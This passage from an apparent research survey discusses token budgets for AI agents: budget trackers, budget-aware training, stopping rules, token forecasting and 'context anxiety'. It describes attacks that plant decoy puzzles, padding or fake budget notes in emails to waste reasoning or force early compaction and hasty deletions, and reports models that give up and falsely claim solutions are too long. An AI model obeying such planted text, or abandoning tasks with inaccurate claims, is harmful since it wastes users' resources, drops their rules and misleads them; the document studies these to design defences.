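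Suppose the inbox assistant estimates from the subject line that an email has an 80% chance of being a newsletter. Archiving a newsletter gains 1 point, archiving a letter from the bank loses 10, and leaving the email alone is worth 0. Archiving now would be worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 points on average, so the best immediate action is to leave the email alone. Reading it first would show whether it is a newsletter and raise the expected value to 0.8. If reading uses 0.1 points' worth of budget, the net value of reading is 0.8 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the assistant should read the email. If an attacker pads the email until reading it uses 1 point's worth, the net value is −0.2, and the assistant should leave the email alone.

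By this rule, an agent would never solve a decoy problem, because the solution can't improve its decision. But a real agent has to estimate the value of solving the problem, and the attacker's text can distort that estimate. For example, Kumar and colleagues built general-purpose decoys that include a claim that the puzzle is essential to the user's question.

The formula also undervalues computations that help only in combination. If it takes two lookups to identify a sender, the first may look worthless alone. *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore uses a fuller definition: the benefit of continuing optimally, minus a penalty for the computation used in the whole sequence. This is rarely practical to calculate, so developers use rougher methods.

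### Telling the agent what is left

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents up to 100 searches and 100 page visits per question. After each tool result, their Budget Tracker adds a note of how many calls the agent has used and how many remain. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 hard web-research questions, the tracker raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 12.2% to 14.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.

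They also compared different limits with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Tracker | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Searches used | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2¢ |
| No | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0¢ |
| No | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9¢ |
| Yes | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8¢ |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that an agent with the tracker and a limit of 10 searches was as accurate as an agent without it and a limit of 100, and cost 31% less. But the agent without the tracker used only about 14 of its 100 searches, so the difference in actual use was much smaller than tenfold. When both agents had a limit of 10, the tracker raised the cost by 31%. The tracker seems to help mainly by getting agents to use more of their budget, since their usual mistake was to stop too soon. An agent that knows it has plenty of budget left might also spend more of it on an attacker's decoy, but the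 study had no attacker.

A more elaborate system, BATS, also plans its searches and checks each proposed answer against the question before deciding whether to continue. It scored 24.6% on BrowseComp, but only 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed the check, so about half of its gain over the basic agent came from continuing to use the budget. When BATS continues or changes direction, it replaces its history with a summary, and that summary could omit a standing rule.

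Later work shows some limits of this approach. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) scores every intermediate step to decide which line of search to pursue, but the scoring uses part of the same token budget. *ContextBudget* (2026) found that budget information helped a search agent only when the agent could manage its context.

### Training agents to stay within a budget

Methods such as L1 train a model to meet a token limit within a single answer. An agent's problem is harder because it must spread one budget over many turns. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) trained two small Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. The models saw their total and remaining budget at every turn. Before training, with 36 steps allowed, the larger model still completed only 37%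 of tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%.

Penalising overspending during training helped a great deal, but some penalties worked better than others. A reward that gave credit only for success within budget came within 3.3 percentage points of the best method, averaged over all the budgets tested. A harsher version gave −1 for any overrun, even if the agent completed the task. It generally produced the agents that kept to their budgets most reliably, but the average gap grew to 6.0 points, perhaps because the agents became too cautious near the limit. Cutting off training runs at the limit widened the gap to 7.6 points. Agents seem to have learned something useful from the runs that continued past it.

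The trained agents also learned to make more calls per step when they had fewer steps. They made about 1.9 with a budget of 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. This is efficient, but an agent that makes several calls at once has fewer chances to react to a bad result.

### Stopping when the answer settles

A harness can also prompt the model for a provisional answer at intervals and stop it once several answers in a row match. If the answer has stopped changing, more thinking probably has little value.

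In principle, this stopping rule is a good defence against decoys, since solving a Sudoku doesn't change the answer to the user's question. But if the model starts with the Sudoku, its first few answers may agree only because they repeat the same early guess. A planted false claim can also produce a wrong answer that never changes. None of the attack studies described so far tested such a rule.

### What model providers offer

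Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a beta feature that gives Claude a token budget for a whole agentic task. The model receives a running countdown and uses it to set priorities and finish in an orderly way. The budget is advisory, so it doesn't replace a hard limit. One Anthropic code example combines a 64,000-token budget with a high effort setting and a separate maximum of 128,000 tokens. AWS's *Extended thinking* describes an older budget that covers only the model's reasoning, and likewise warns that it is a target and actual use can vary.

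Effort settings adjust how much a model reasons without specifying a number of tokens. They offer limited protection against decoys, as these averages from Kumar and colleagues show:

| Effort | Reasoning tokens, no attack | Reasoning tokens, attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 350 | 4,940 | 14.3× |
| Medium | 750 | 7,310 | 9.7× |
| High | 810 | 10,180 | 12.6× |

Low effort roughly halved the waste compared with high effort, but an attacked run at low effort still used six times as many reasoning tokens as a normal run at high effort.

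### How well agents predict their own token use

To plan a budget, an agent needs some idea of how many tokens its task will use. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to predict their token use on 500 software-repair tasks, after letting them inspect the code and run commands. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, so the predictions explained no more than about 15% of the variation. All the models tended to guess too low. Two older Claude models also used more than twice as many tokens on the prediction as on the task, although GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many.

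Some of this error is unavoidable, because the same agent can use very different numbers of tokens on the same task. The highest token count among four runs was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases the difference was 30-fold. Runs with high counts weren't noticeably more accurate than those with intermediate counts, and in them the agent more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

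Agents can update their forecasts as they work, but they often recognise failure late. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, showed five models their own recorded runs, one turn at a time. At each turn, the model had to estimate how much more the task would use or declare it impossible. Across all 20 combinations of model and task type, the estimates were too low more often than too high. On runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

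Stopping at the first estimate of "impossible" would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. These savings don't account for the tokens used to ask for an estimate at every turn. *TokenCast* (2026), which also forecasts token use during a run, reports a 21.3% saving in a replay test. Neither result involves an attacker, who could exploit a stopping rule by making an easy task look impossible.

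### Setting effort from the user's request

If an agent decides how hard to think after reading a stranger's text, the stranger can influence that decision. Kumar and colleagues therefore suggest setting the effort based on the user's question alone, but they didn't test this.

This would prevent the attacker from raising the budget, but it is often hard to tell from a question how much work the answer will take. "Has the refund deadline passed?" might require reading one line of a web page or a long contract. Suppose 90 of 100 such questions need 1,000 reasoning tokens each and the other 10 need 8,000. If the limit is 2,000 tokens per question, the agent will run out on the 10 hard ones even without an attacker. Raising the limit to 8,000 lets it answer them all, but a decoy in the source for an easy question can then waste 7,000 tokens.

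Better forecasting is unlikely to remove this trade-off. The agents that Bai and colleagues tested had access to the code and still predicted poorly, so a forecast from the request alone would probably be worse. Human experts' difficulty ratings were also only a rough guide to token use. Of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour.

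The request is a better guide to the stakes. Without opening any messages, a harness can rate deleting email as riskier than summarising it, and allow more checking before a deletion. In the metareasoning formula, higher stakes increase the value of a better decision. To allow for difficult tasks, the harness could start with a modest token limit and raise it only when it confirms progress or the user agrees. An attacker could still make the agent ask for more tokens, but couldn't approve the increase.

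The countdown also needs protection. Budget Tracker puts its notes right after tool results, where an attacker could plant a false one, and one of Chen's attacks on summaries already imitated a message about the token budget. A harness could reduce this risk by putting the real count in the system message, which outsiders can't edit.

### Finishing early under pressure

Agents that know their budget is shrinking sometimes finish too soon. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, called this "context anxiety", a name that needn't imply any feelings. *The model that learned to worry*, a second-hand account by fischerafael, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts and wrapped up tasks early when it seemed to be near the end of its context window, and that it consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left.

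*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross et al., 2026) studied a similar behaviour in six models from 2025. It used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which moving *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. All the solutions fitted within the models' token limits, but models sometimes gave up and claimed the solution would be too long. This accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's, but only 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

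After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, runs with signs of context anxiety were 15 percentage points less accurate. Some of that gap follows by definition, since a model that gives up doesn't solve the puzzle. But even the correct answers in these runs were 54% longer than those in the other runs. Igbinedion and colleagues blame poor estimates of token use, because models overestimated their use by 24% in the runs with signs of context anxiety and underestimated it by 19% in the others. However, they asked for the estimates after the models had finished, so the results don't show that a wrong estimate made a model give up.

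They also fine-tuned a small open model on correct solutions that showed no context anxiety. On seven-disk puzzles, the rate of context anxiety fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, which is probably one more puzzle out of 30. Most of the runs in which the model no longer gave up apparently still failed.

An agent has to compare the tokens it needs with the tokens it has left, and it can misjudge either. An agent that underestimates both could still finish early, so these findings don't necessarily conflict with the evidence that agents underestimate how many tokens tasks take.

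Newer models can also compact their own context too early. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) measured how much of a 128,000-token budget models had used when they first compacted. Kimi's median was about 84% when it was told to wait until 85%, and 29% without that instruction. Opus almost never compacted with the instruction, but without it, its median was 16%, or about 20,000 tokens. An attacker might therefore need much less text to trigger compaction and put a standing rule at risk if the model hasn't been told to wait.

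An attacker could also try to make an agent finish early. Anthropic's task budgets count tool results, so a stranger's long email brings the countdown closer to zero. If the inbox assistant has 60,000 tokens left and one email uses 40,000 of them, it may archive messages without asking the user first. This is plausible, since some models abandoned hard problems when researchers told them to hurry, but none of the studies here tested it.

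### What to do when the budget runs low

An agent that is running out of tokens should keep its standing rules, avoid actions it can't undo, and hand the task to a person if it can't finish safely. Enforcing this in the harness is better than relying on the model, whose judgment may already be impaired.

The harness also has to start the handover early enough. If the history has 30,000 tokens, the next tool result could add 10,000, and the handover note needs 2,000, the harness should keep at least 42,000 tokens in reserve. If ordinary code wrote the note, as it does for finished subtasks in Bounded Autonomy, the note would use no model tokens.

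Only the first of these measures has much direct evidence from attacks:

| Measure | Tested under attack? | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rules word for word | Yes | Chen's pinning withstood two attacks but was less reliable when the attacker impersonated the operator |
| Block irreversible actions | Not as a response to a low budget | Ying and colleagues found no violations when agents had no forbidden action available |
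| Hand over to a person | No | Lin and colleagues estimated the effect of stopping early, with no attacker and no person taking over |

Bounded Autonomy's attack tests didn't check whether a stopped task was safe to hand over, so they don't fill this gap. Researchers could test this more directly by draining the inbox assistant's budget with harmless-looking email and counting how often it deletes messages without asking. They could run the test with the delete tool always available, and again with a harness that removes the tool when the budget runs low.
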